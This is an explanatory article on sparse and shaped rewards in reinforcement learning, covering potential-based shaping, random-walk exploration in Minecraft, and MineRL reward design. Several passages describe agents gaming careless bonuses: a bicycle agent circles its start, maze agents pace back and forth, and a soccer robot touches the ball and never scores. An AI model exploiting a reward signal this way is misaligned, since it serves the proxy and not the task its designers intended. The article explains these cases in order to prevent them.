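# Sparse and Shaped Rewards in Hard-Exploration Tasks: Curiosity, Self-Imitation and CLIP-Style Rewards Compared

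## Rewards, policies and the rules for adding to a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. The method has been used to train robot controllers and programs that play Go and Atari games, and it is part of the training of today's large language models.

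All of this depends on the agent receiving some reward. Many tasks give a reward only for finishing, and an untrained agent behaves more or less at random, so it may never finish a long task and never get a reward to learn from. Researchers call a task hard-exploration when random behaviour almost never reaches any reward. The best-known examples come from two video games. In Minecraft, getting a diamond means gathering wood, making a series of tools and digging deep underground. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, the agent must get through a long series of jumps and ladders to score its first points. The common remedy is to reward the agent for something besides success. This can work very well, but it can also teach the agent to collect the extra rewards and ignore the task, so researchers have developed a theory of which extra rewards are safe.

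### A small maze

This section defines its terms using a maze small enough to work out by hand. The maze has four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with the goal just east of cell 4 and a dead-end alcove just south of cell 2. The agent starts in cell 1. At each step it tries to move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

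The state is a complete description of the situation, which in the maze is the agent's position. An action is a choice the agent can make, which in the maze is one of four moves. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the basic concepts, distinguishes the state from an observation, which may be incomplete. For example, a Minecraft agent sees the picture on the screen but not what lies behind a hill. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. The policy may be random, in which case it gives each action a probability. An episode is one attempt at the task, which ends with success, death or the time limit. In the maze, the limit is 100 steps.

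The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma) once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal gets its reward on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that looks into the alcove on the way needs six steps, for a return of 0.9⁵ = 0.590. Discounting favours earlier rewards and keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

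The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. Under the policy "take the shortest way to the goal", cell 4 has value 1, cell 3 has 0.9, cell 2 has 0.81, and cell 1 and the alcove have 0.729. Under the policy "always go west", every cell has value 0. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage of the action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For an agent otherwise on the shortest way, stepping from cell 2 into the alcove has a Q of 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. Cell 2 has a value of 0.81, so the advantage is −0.154. The true values are unknown during training, so the agent keeps an estimate of V and takes the advantage to be how much better an action turned out than estimated.

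### The update, and why it can be zero

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of the policy network directly. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list several forms of the update. A simple one is

θ ← θ + α · Σₜ Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), with Âₜ = (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …) − V(sₜ).

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took at step t, and ∇ log π is the direction to move θ to make that action more probable. The sign of the estimated advantage Âₜ determines whether the update makes the action more or less probable, and its magnitude scales the update. α is a small step size.

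Suppose no episode reaches the goal. Every reward is 0, so every return is 0. If the value estimate is also 0, then Âₜ = 0 − 0 = 0 at every step, every term of the sum is 0, and the policy parameters θ do not change, however many episodes are run.

A wrong value estimate does not help the agent learn. If V starts at 0.2 everywhere, every action gets an advantage of −0.2. But the probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, so pushing them all down equally cancels out on average and leaves only noise. V also moves towards 0, because the agent fits it to the returns it observes, which are all 0. Q-learning, the main alternative, has the same problem. It stores an estimate of Q for each state and action, and after each step moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. If all the estimates start at 0 and the agent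 receives no reward, they stay at 0.

One success changes the policy, but only slightly at first. If the agent reaches the goal by chance on its thirtieth step, the last move gets an advantage of 1 and the first gets 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05. Every move gets some credit, including those into walls.

### Sparse, dense and shaped rewards

The maze has a sparse reward, one that is zero at nearly every step. A dense reward changes at most steps, so the agent can use it to judge whether it is getting closer. A reward can be non-zero at every step and still not provide this information. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) train some of their agents on a grid where every step gives a reward of −1, whatever its direction, which penalizes wandering but doesn't indicate the way out.

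Reward shaping adds a term F to the task reward, so the agent trains on r′ = r + F, but its designers still evaluate it on r alone. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term only for this additive case. The standard theorems apply directly only to this case, not to schemes that replace the task reward with a learned or generated one.

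Suppose the designer of the maze adds 0.5 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal, and nothing for a step away. Going straight to the goal now returns 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.729 × 1.5 = 2.45. But an agent that paces back and forth between cells 1 and 2 collects 0.5 on every second step, for a total return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63, so the best policy under the new reward never finishes the task. Without discounting, going straight to the goal returns 3, and a hundred steps of pacing return 25.

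A smaller bonus can prevent this loop, but how small it must be depends on the discount. From cell 4, entering the goal gives a return of 1 + b for a bonus of b, while stepping back and forth forever gives 0.9b / 0.19, so looping has the higher return for any b above about 0.27. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the threshold drops to about 0.02. A designer who does not know how long the task takes, or how the discount and the bonus interact, can only guess at a safe bonus.

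An added reward can draw an agent away from its task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away. It learned to circle the starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simplified numerical example: each step carries a penalty of 1, each step in the right direction earns 3, and reaching the goal earns 100 once. A step forward and a step back then net +1, and the agent can repeat the pair indefinitely. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that earns so much for touching the ball that scoring no longer matters.

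### Potential-based shaping

The trouble with the 0.5 bonus is that the agent earns it going forwards and keeps it going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that closes this loophole. Give every state a score Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to s′ add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a better-scored state and loses reward when it moves away again. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever scores the designer picks. They also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy rank highest unless the designer knows something more about the task.

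The proof takes a few lines. Write out the discounted sum of F along an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with the next, and so on. This leaves only −Φ(s₀) from the start and a last term, γᵀΦ, from the state in which the episode ends after T steps. The last term is zero if Φ is zero wherever an episode ends. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks it to zero, provided Φ is bounded. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions can't change because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

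In the maze, let Φ be −0.5 times the number of steps to the goal, so that it is −2 in cell 1 and in the alcove, −1.5, −1 and −0.5 in cells 2, 3 and 4, and 0 at the goal. The four moves of the shortest route earn 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. Their discounted sum is 0.65 + 0.54 + 0.4455 + 0.3645 = 2, which is −Φ of cell 1. An agent that paces between cells 1 and 2 earns 0.65 going east and loses 0.30 going west. If it never stops, its discounted total is also (0.65 − 0.27) / 0.19 = 2.

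| Behaviour | Task reward only | With the 0.5 bonus | With F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.73 | 2.45 | 2.73 |
| To the goal by way of the alcove | 0.59 | 2.48 | 2.59 |
| Pacing between cells 1 and 2 | 0 | 2.63 | 2.00 |
| Pushing against the wall in cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The careless bonus reverses the order of the top three, and even the pointless detour beats the direct route. Each total in the potential-based column is the task total plus 2. Contrary to a common description of the theorem, the pacing agent still earns a net positive reward on every lap. As Bahrpeyma correctly explains, moves around a loop can earn positive shaping reward, but looping can't raise a policy's shaping total because that total is the same for every policy.

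The potential has to be zero when an episode ends, because no later step can subtract it. If the alcove were a trapdoor that ended the episode, and the designer had left its potential at 3, falling in would return 0.81 × 3 + 2 = 4.43, far more than reaching the goal. Müller and Kudenko apply the same condition to episodes that run out of time.

Klassen's proof uses the fact that shaping turns Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). In cell 2, this raises the Q of all four moves by 1.5, so the best move stays the same.

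### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how long an agent takes to find it. Right after the proof, a University of Queensland textbook warns that potential-based shaping "may either increase or decrease the time taken to learn."

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the guarantee also doesn't help with choosing Φ. A constant Φ passes the test, and so does a misleading one. If the maze's designer wrongly believed that the alcove was next to the goal and raised the alcove's potential to 0, stepping into it from cell 2 would earn 1.5, against 0.6 for the correct step east. An agent that learns from these rewards would probably spend its early episodes in that dead end, and the guarantee covers only what happens after it gets out.

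The ideal potential Φ(s) is the value of s under the best policy. In a maze like this one, it makes the shaped reward exactly 0 for every best action and negative for every other, so the agent need only look one step ahead. But knowing those values means having already solved the task, so in practice designers approximate them. Ng and colleagues tested their method on a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. They roughly estimated the steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. For a second grid, in which the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, they used a potential that rose with the number of flags collected. Designing these potentials required knowing the map or the order of the subgoals.

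Even a perfect Φ can fail to help. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose Q-values start at Φ instead of zero. Such shaping therefore acts as a first guess, and how much it helps depends on the values already in the Q-table. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal values as the potential. When they started all Q-values at −1 or at 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 gave good results quickly, but the agent took a long time to settle. Starting at 0.01 removed that delay.

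Estimates of −1 cause a problem in the maze. With the ideal potential, pushing against the wall in cell 1 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.073. The update moves that action's estimate towards −0.073 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.973, which is above −1. Pushing against the wall now has the highest estimate in the cell, so a greedy agent does it again.

Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state that does not end the episode. In theory this makes no difference, because it shifts all returns equally. In a second set of grid experiments, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, only the constant that matched the starting Q-values led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. But on the grid that gives a reward of -1 per step, the matching constant made the potentials so negative that any ending, including running out of time, earned a large positive F. Some runs learned fast, while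 others got stuck heading for the cell where time had run out before.

Policy-gradient agents have a version of the same difficulty, and shaping doesn't necessarily fix the zero update. Schulman and colleagues show that potential-based shaping leaves the advantage of every action unchanged under any given policy. If an agent never reaches the goal and computes its advantages from full returns, its shaped return from cell 1 is 2 whatever it does, so all four moves are reinforced equally and the policy doesn't change on average. Shaping can help if the advantage estimate gives less weight to later rewards, as the one Schulman and colleagues propose does, because the 0.65 for stepping east then counts for more than the later rewards that offset it. This benefit fades as the agent learns its value estimate. Once the value estimate has risen to 2 for cell 1 and 1.5 for cell 2, the step east has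 an advantage of 0.65 + 0.9 × 1.5 − 2 = 0, so the agent needs to find the goal before then.

The theorem does not establish when shaping speeds up learning. Laud and DeJong (2003) give a partial answer in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, using what they call the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that carries information about it. In the bare maze, the horizon from cell 1 is four decisions, and a good Φ cuts it to one. According to Bahrpeyma's summary of their result, when the horizon is short, learning time grows only polynomially with the size of a critical region of the task, and not with the size of the whole task. This favours shaping terms that already contain a good deal of knowledge about the task.

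### Where the added signal comes from

That knowledge can come from a designer, who writes it in by hand, for example as a milestone reward, which is given once for an intermediate achievement such as crafting a wooden pickaxe. A curiosity bonus needs no advance knowledge of the route to the goal. The agent rewards itself when it meets something new or badly predicted, but such bonuses are not usually potential-based and can change which policy is best. In self-imitation, the agent learns from its own past by training its policy to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. A pretrained model can also provide guidance. In a CLIP-style reward, a network turns what the agent sees and a text describing the goal into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the reward measures how well they match. A pretrained model can also supply Φ itself, as a vision-language model does in *Automating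 Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

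## Why an unrewarded agent stays near its starting point: looking for trees in Minecraft

Getting a diamond in Minecraft starts with wood, so an agent must first find a tree. In *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put an untrained agent with a random policy on the game's grassy plains and measured the farthest it got from its starting point. The average was 3.0 blocks in 200 steps, 5.0 in 500 and 7.1 in 1,000, where a block is one of the cubes that make up the game's world. Trees on the plains are usually more than 20 blocks away.

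### Distance grows with the square root of time

The agent keeps moving, but most of its moves undo earlier ones. Suppose each step takes it a distance ℓ in a random direction. If the steps are the vectors x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the squared distance from the start is

|x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ|² = nℓ² + (the sum of xᵢ · xⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j).

Two independent random directions are as likely to be opposed as aligned, so each product xᵢ · xⱼ averages zero. The average squared distance is therefore nℓ², and the typical distance is ℓ√n. The farthest distance reached during the walk also grows as √n, with a larger constant. Physicists call this kind of motion diffusion.

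The Minecraft figures fit square-root growth well. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of steps gives 0.21, 0.22 and 0.22. If distance had grown in proportion to time, an agent that got 3 blocks away in 200 steps would have got 15 blocks away in 1,000.

If the law continues to hold, reaching 20 blocks takes 1,000 × (20 / 7.1)² steps, or about 8,000. This is an extrapolation from three points, and an agent that has gone 20 blocks in a random direction may have walked away from the nearest tree. Yuan and colleagues trained such skills in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Each episode starts afresh, so the agent can't accumulate 8,000 steps of travel over eight episodes. The distances at 1,000 steps had a standard deviation of 4.9, so 20 blocks is 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If the distances were normally distributed, about four episodes in a thousand would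 get that far.

### When one mistake loses all progress

Diffusion is slow, but it can still cover a long distance given enough time, since going twice as far takes four times as many steps. A task that needs a fixed sequence of correct actions is much harder to complete by chance. To compare them, suppose we remove the alcove from the small maze in the previous section and let the corridor have n cells. An agent that picks its moves at random goes east a quarter of the time, goes west a quarter of the time, and otherwise bumps into a wall. It takes 4i steps on average to get from cell i to the next one, so it takes 2n(n + 1) steps on average to reach the goal.

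If any move other than east instead sends the agent back to cell 1, the agent needs n correct moves in a row. It must first make n − 1 in a row and then choose the right move out of four, so each extra cell multiplies the average time by slightly more than four. The average is (4/3)(4ⁿ − 1) steps.

| Cells in the corridor | Mistakes cost a little ground | Any mistake sends the agent back to cell 1 | Agent restarts from the farthest cell it has reached |
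|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 steps | 340 steps | 16 steps |
| 10 | 220 steps | 1.4 million steps | 40 steps |
| 20 | 840 steps | 1.5 trillion steps | 80 steps |

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states as a general rule that the time needed to explore by random walk grows exponentially with the size of the environment. This is true of the third column, but not of the second column or an open plain.

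Minecraft has both kinds of difficulty. Finding a tree depends on diffusion, while cutting it down requires the agent to keep attacking the same block. Yuan and colleagues identify this second requirement as a separate exploration problem. An agent that attacks with probability one half at each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of attacking on ten given steps in a row, and about a one in a million chance for twenty.

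The layout of an environment can affect whether an agent finds the goal without extra reward. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) compares two mazes built in the shooting game Doom. In the first, where corridors connect eight rooms, an agent with no extra reward sometimes found the goal. The second is larger, and its rooms work like a flytrap. Their walls are V-shaped, with a small exit at the point of each V, and getting through it takes a series of precise moves. The same agent learned nothing useful there in three runs.

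One simple remedy is to make the random moves more persistent. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) studied agents that usually take the action they currently rate best and take a random one with probability ε. In an open grid, with ε at 0.5 or below, such an agent hardly ever left a narrow band around its usual path. They instead had the agent repeat each random action for a random number of steps. The diffusion formula suggests why this helps. An agent that holds each choice for k steps takes n/k strides of length kℓ, so it typically gets ℓ√(kn) from its start. Holding each choice for 16 steps therefore takes it four times as far in the same time as choosing anew at every step.

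Letting the agent keep its progress instead of starting over brings a bigger gain, as the last column of the table shows. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, ran groups of agents that each held one random action for 3 to 20 steps, with an occasional different one mixed in. Whenever an agent died, their program moved it to the position of the most successful survivor, breaking ties in favour of unfamiliar states. On Montezuma's Revenge, these nearly random agents found routes worth 98,249 points on average. The method needs a simulator that can restore any earlier state, which a robot in the real world doesn't have. It also needs the measure of unfamiliarity to recognize the frontier, and exploration failed without it.

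### No reward, so nothing to learn from

Distance from the tree matters because an agent that never gets a reward gets a zero update, so training doesn't lead it to favor one action over another. When Yuan and colleagues trained agents to harvest logs from ordinary starting points, the success rate was 0.00. When they put the target close to the start, it was 0.44. An agent trained to imitate human play reached 0.16. Closer starts also helped with the other four skills. Success rates for two of them rose from 0.40 to 0.99 and from 0.26 to 0.81, and the other two rose from 0.04 to about 0.15. The averages cover only three training runs, but the jump for logs is large, and it shows that the agents could learn to cut wood when trees were nearby.

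For mining tasks, Yuan and colleagues also gave these agents a reward based on the distance to the target, measured by simulated laser beams, and set it to −2 whenever the beams detected no target. An agent that never comes within range of a tree therefore gets −2 at every step, a dense reward that carries no information. They also recall earlier tests in which PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, failed to learn to milk a cow or shear a sheep from a reward for success alone, even with the animal within 10 blocks.

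How often a task gives rewards is a poor measure of its difficulty. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) removed up to four unrewarded moves from a small map with three rewarded ones. This raised the share of moves with a reward, but agents moving at random reached the exit less often.

Molinghen and Lenaerts also trained teams of four agents in a grid world with coloured lasers. A beam kills any agent of another colour, but an agent of the same colour can block it so that the others can cross. The agents have to cross the beams but earn no reward for doing so. Two algorithms designed to discover subgoals did no better there than a standard algorithm already known to fail. On another map, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a potential-based reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser, and the agents learned a good policy much faster. Delaying that reward by one to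 four steps made the results worse, although the number of rewards stayed the same. The reward therefore helps most when it arrives at the step the agent has to learn.

### Losing the randomness that would find the reward

The zero-update calculation suggests that an unrewarded agent stays as random as it was, and so keeps its small chance of success, but this doesn't always hold for neural networks. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) studies an algorithm that learns one fixed action for each state and adds noise to explore. A second network, the critic, estimates Q, and training pushes the action in whichever direction raises that estimate.

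Matheron and colleagues used a very simple test task. The agent moves along a line, and even the smallest step to the left from its starting point earns the reward. When they removed the reward, the policy still drifted quickly to one extreme, either always full speed left or always full speed right. This happened because the critic's estimates are never perfectly flat at the start, and the policy follows their slope.

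With the reward back in place, success depended on how early the agent found it. Over 10,000 runs, every agent that found the reward within its first 50 steps solved the task. Among those that had not found it after 1,600 steps, 87% eventually solved the task. The rest had drifted to the right, where the critic's estimates had become flat and gave the policy no direction. Replacing their experience with perfect examples after 20,000 steps didn't get them unstuck.

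This mechanism depends on a policy that outputs a single continuous action, so it doesn't carry over directly to the PPO agents in Minecraft, which sample from a list of actions, but a different mechanism might affect them. Many PPO implementations divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that this amplifies estimation noise when the standard deviation is small. It is also very small for an agent that has found no reward, so estimation errors could turn into full-sized updates. But the experiment used language models that had nearly mastered their training problems, so applying the result to agents with no reward at all is a guess.

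The evidence is better for agents that have already found some reward. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained agents to bid in auctions, where a sharp threshold separates winning from losing bids. Some policies improved substantially, then fell to almost no reward as the agents sampled informative outcomes less and less often. A common precaution is to reward the agent for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tests this on tuning another algorithm's settings, where PPO had settled early on a poor policy. The entropy bonus prevented the early settling but did not lead the agent to a good policy, and at higher strengths the agent never settled at all.

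Any loss of randomness does more harm in longer tasks. *EPO* (2025) argues that, for language-model agents with sparse rewards, the variety of whole episodes shrinks exponentially with their length. If a policy goes from four equally likely choices per step to two, the number of possible 20-step sequences falls by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. An agent that has learned the task should become less random, so *Long-MDR* (2026) counts a fall in entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising.

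### A small reward nearby

Small rewards that are easy to find are one cause of lost randomness. Once the agent has found one, training makes the actions that led to it more likely and those that would have led to a better reward less likely.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) provides the cleanest test, because only the reward changes. The agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, as in the unforgiving corridor, but the path stays the same for the whole episode, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can work it out piece by piece. When the only reward was 1 for success, agents with five different kinds of memory network succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes. Malegaonkar and colleagues then added a reward of about 0.0008 for stepping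 back onto a known tile. An agent can collect at most 0.1 this way in a 128-step episode, a tenth of the reward for finishing, but success fell to between 2% and 7%.

*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* describes a similar trap in a three-dimensional maze. One corridor has apples worth 0.05 each, and the other has a single reward of 1 at its far end. Neither the ordinary agent nor the two agents with novelty bonuses reliably learned to leave the apples, though again there were only three runs. *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that PPO got stuck on the smaller of two rewards about half the time in a grid world. The smaller reward, worth 0.5, stayed in a fixed place, while the larger one, worth 1, moved each time the agent reached it.

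An agent that prefers the apples is sometimes right. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 400 steps away is worth 0.018 now, which is less than one nearby apple. Malegaonkar and colleagues ruled this out for their task, where even collecting the tiny reward forever would be worth only 0.16 after discounting.

### Penalties that teach the agent to do nothing

A small penalty can do a lot of harm. In another version of the same invisible-path task, Malegaonkar and colleagues penalized the agent 1/128 for every step off the path. The best policy never leaves the path, so the penalty doesn't change which policy is best. But all six types of network, including one without memory, ended with a success rate of 0.00.

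An agent that makes 60 wrong steps loses 0.47, so exploring is worthwhile only if it succeeds in about half of its episodes. Early in training it succeeds far less often than that, so it does better by staying put, which loses nothing. A novelty bonus offset the penalty's effect for the agents with memory. The success rate of one rose from 0.00 to 0.55, almost exactly what it achieved with the bonus and no penalty.

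Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, found the same problem in a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Reaching the top adds 100 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the acceleration. Driving at full power for a 1,000-step episode without reaching the top therefore gives a total reward of -100, while standing still gives 0. They tested two versions of the algorithm that Matheron and colleagues studied, running each 1,000 times. Within 50,000 steps, the version with noise added to its actions reached the top in 22% of trials, and the version with noise added to its network did so in 42%. Nearly random policies, chosen without regard to the reward, reached the top in about 3,800 steps on average.

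Colas and colleagues are probably right to blame the penalty, but their comparison changes two things at once. The random policies ignored the reward, and each also kept the same parameters for a whole episode, which makes movement more persistent. Dabney and colleagues' argument implies that this persistence alone would help.

The evidence on death penalties is even thinner. In the laser world, dying subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. The agents that never learned to cross may have stayed away because crossing earned nothing, or because the lasers were dangerous. Rewarding them for crossing would help in either case, so we can't tell from the experiments of Molinghen and Lenaerts which explanation is right.

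### Rewarding the agent for covering ground

Yuan and colleagues addressed the missing trees by making search a separate skill with its own reward. Their system, Plan4MC, divides tasks into finding things, manipulating them (chopping a tree, say) and crafting. For the finding skill, a high-level policy uses the agent's past positions to pick where to go next, and a low-level policy moves the agent there. They divided a square of 110 by 110 blocks around the start into cells of 10 by 10, and gave the high-level policy a reward of 1 each time the agent entered a cell for the first time in an episode. This simple novelty bonus doesn't distort another task, because the skill's only purpose is to cover ground.

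They trained the low-level policy first, on goals 10 blocks away. Part of its reward is the reduction in distance to the goal at each step, which is undiscounted potential-based shaping with Φ equal to minus the distance. The high-level policy then has a much easier problem than the original agent, because each of its choices moves the agent several blocks instead of a single step. Even random choices should soon take it into a new cell and earn a reward.

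Yuan and colleagues compared the result with the random policy and with a hand-coded policy that always runs forward and jumps while turning left or right at random. The last column of the table applies the square-root law to their 1,000-step figures and is not their own work.

| Policy | Farthest distance in 200 steps | In 500 steps | In 1,000 steps | Estimated steps to reach 20 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
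| Random | 3.0 blocks | 5.0 blocks | 7.1 blocks | 8,000 |
| Hand-coded walking | 7.1 blocks | 11.7 blocks | 18.0 blocks | 1,200 |
| Finding skill | 12.6 blocks | 18.5 blocks | 25.7 blocks | 600 |

At 1,000 steps, walking forward, which takes no learning, accounts for more than half of the improvement. The finding skill gets 1.4 times as far as walking forward does. Distance from the start probably understates the skill's advantage, because it is rewarded for the number of cells it visits, and a good search may well curve back towards the start.

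During a task, the agent explores until its simulated laser beams detect the target, then walks up to it and switches to the next skill. To measure how much the finding skill contributes, Yuan and colleagues ran Plan4MC without it, so the agent had to search using its policies for chopping or shearing. They tested 40 tasks in four groups, with 30 episodes per task.

| Group of tasks | With the finding skill | Without it |
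|---|---|---|
| Cutting trees | 0.417 | 0.187 |
| Mining stone | 0.293 | 0.097 |
| Mining ore | 0.267 | 0.243 |
| Interacting with animals | 0.320 | 0.170 |

The small gap for ore is a useful check, because Plan4MC doesn't use the finding skill to look for iron. Yuan and colleagues write that the version without the skill did worse on every task, but their figures show it ahead on three of the ten ore tasks, by two episodes out of 30 each time, which could easily be chance. The results for individual skills are clearer. Six skills that need a target in the world succeeded 16% to 71% of the time when the finding skill had run first, and 2% to 7% of the time without it. Placing an object, which requires no search, succeeded 77% of the time with the finding skill and 79% without.

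The manipulation policies in these tests had learned from favourable starts, where the simulator placed trees or animals nearby. Yuan and colleagues also tried a version without this help. In each training episode, the finding skill runs first, and the next policy starts learning wherever it ends up. Agents trained this way did better on three of the four groups, with success at cutting trees rising from 0.417 to 0.543, but worse on ore, where success fell from 0.267 to 0.197.

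## Diamond mining with a reward for every item on the way

Cutting a log is the first of twelve steps to a diamond in Minecraft, and several of the later steps are even harder to complete by chance. Researchers therefore usually reward every step. They also tend to simplify the controls, ease the game's rules or supply recordings of human play, which makes it hard to tell how much of an agent's success is due to the rewards.

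### From log to diamond

The standard version of the task comes from the MineRL competitions, whose rules Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021) set out in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*. The agent starts at a random place in a newly generated world with an empty inventory. It sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and a count of the items it carries, and 20 times a second it chooses how to turn, move, hit, craft or smelt. An episode ends when the agent dies, gets a diamond or reaches 18,000 steps (15 minutes of play).

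The agent earns each reward once per episode, when it first gets the item. The last column adds up the rewards so far.

| Item | How the agent gets it | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | Craft from a log | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | Craft from planks | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft from planks and sticks at the table | 8 | 19 |
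| Cobblestone | Mine with the wooden pickaxe | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | Craft from cobblestone at the table | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft from cobblestone and sticks at the table | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt the ore in the furnace | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft from ingots and sticks at the table | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | Mine deep underground with the iron pickaxe | 1,024 | 1,571 |

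The rewards roughly double along the chain, and the diamond accounts for 65% of the total. An agent can occasionally skip a step, for example by taking an item from a village chest. *EviCraft* (2026), which tests six models on a longer list of 22 milestones, therefore credits a run with a milestone if the run reaches that one or any later one.

The 2019 competition drew more than 1,000 registrations and 662 full submissions (Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). Entrants could use a dataset of 60 million recorded moments of human play, but their agents had to learn from scratch in four days on a fixed machine. No agent obtained a diamond.

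### Rewarding distance instead of items

Guss and colleagues also provided easier practice tasks, and one of them, Navigate, isolates the effect of a dense reward. The agent has a compass that points to a goal 64 metres away. The sparse version gives only a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. The dense version adds a reward at each step, worth 1 for every metre the agent moves closer and −1 for every metre it moves farther away. This is undiscounted potential-based shaping, as in Plan4MC's finding skill, so the rewards for moving forward and back cancel.

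In another practice task, Treechop, the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns a reward of 1 for each log, up to 64. The table gives average scores over each agent's best 100 consecutive episodes. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a lookup table of estimates, A2C is a policy-gradient method, and behavioural cloning trains a network to copy the actions of human players.

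| Agent | Navigate, sparse | Navigate, dense | Treechop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1.0 | −4.4 | 3.8 |
| A2C | 0.0 | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| DQN | 0.0 | 55.6 | 3.7 |
| DQN pretrained on human play | 6.0 | 95.0 | 4.2 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.2 | 5.6 | 43.9 |
| Humans | 100.0 | 164.0 | 64.0 |

The dense reward clearly helped DQN, but A2C learned nothing from it. The two Navigate columns aren't on the same scale. Humans score 164 on the dense version because they collect 64 for the distance on top of the 100 for reaching the goal. DQN's 55.6 doesn't show that it ever reached the goal, since an agent that always stopped eight or nine metres short would score about the same. A failed episode earns at most 64 and a successful one 164, so the pretrained agent, which averaged 95, must have succeeded in at least 31% of episodes, compared with 6% on the sparse version.

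Results on Treechop are more discouraging because neither DQN nor A2C beat random moves, even though trees are all around and every log earns a reward. Yuan and colleagues got agents to learn by starting them closer to a tree, but those agents also received a shaped reward for approaching it. Guss and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is working out which of many earlier actions led to a reward.

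### What a script for crafting adds

Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, tested several tricks that competition entrants commonly use. They gave a DQN agent simplified controls, let it act once every eight frames, and compared three versions on the diamond task, with five training runs per version and 200 test episodes per run.

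The first version used MineRL's own rewards. The second version gave a reward for every item the agent still needed, so a second and third log also counted, and split the work among separate agents, one for each item. The third version also replaced the crafting agents with fixed scripts, since making a pickaxe always takes the same sequence of actions.

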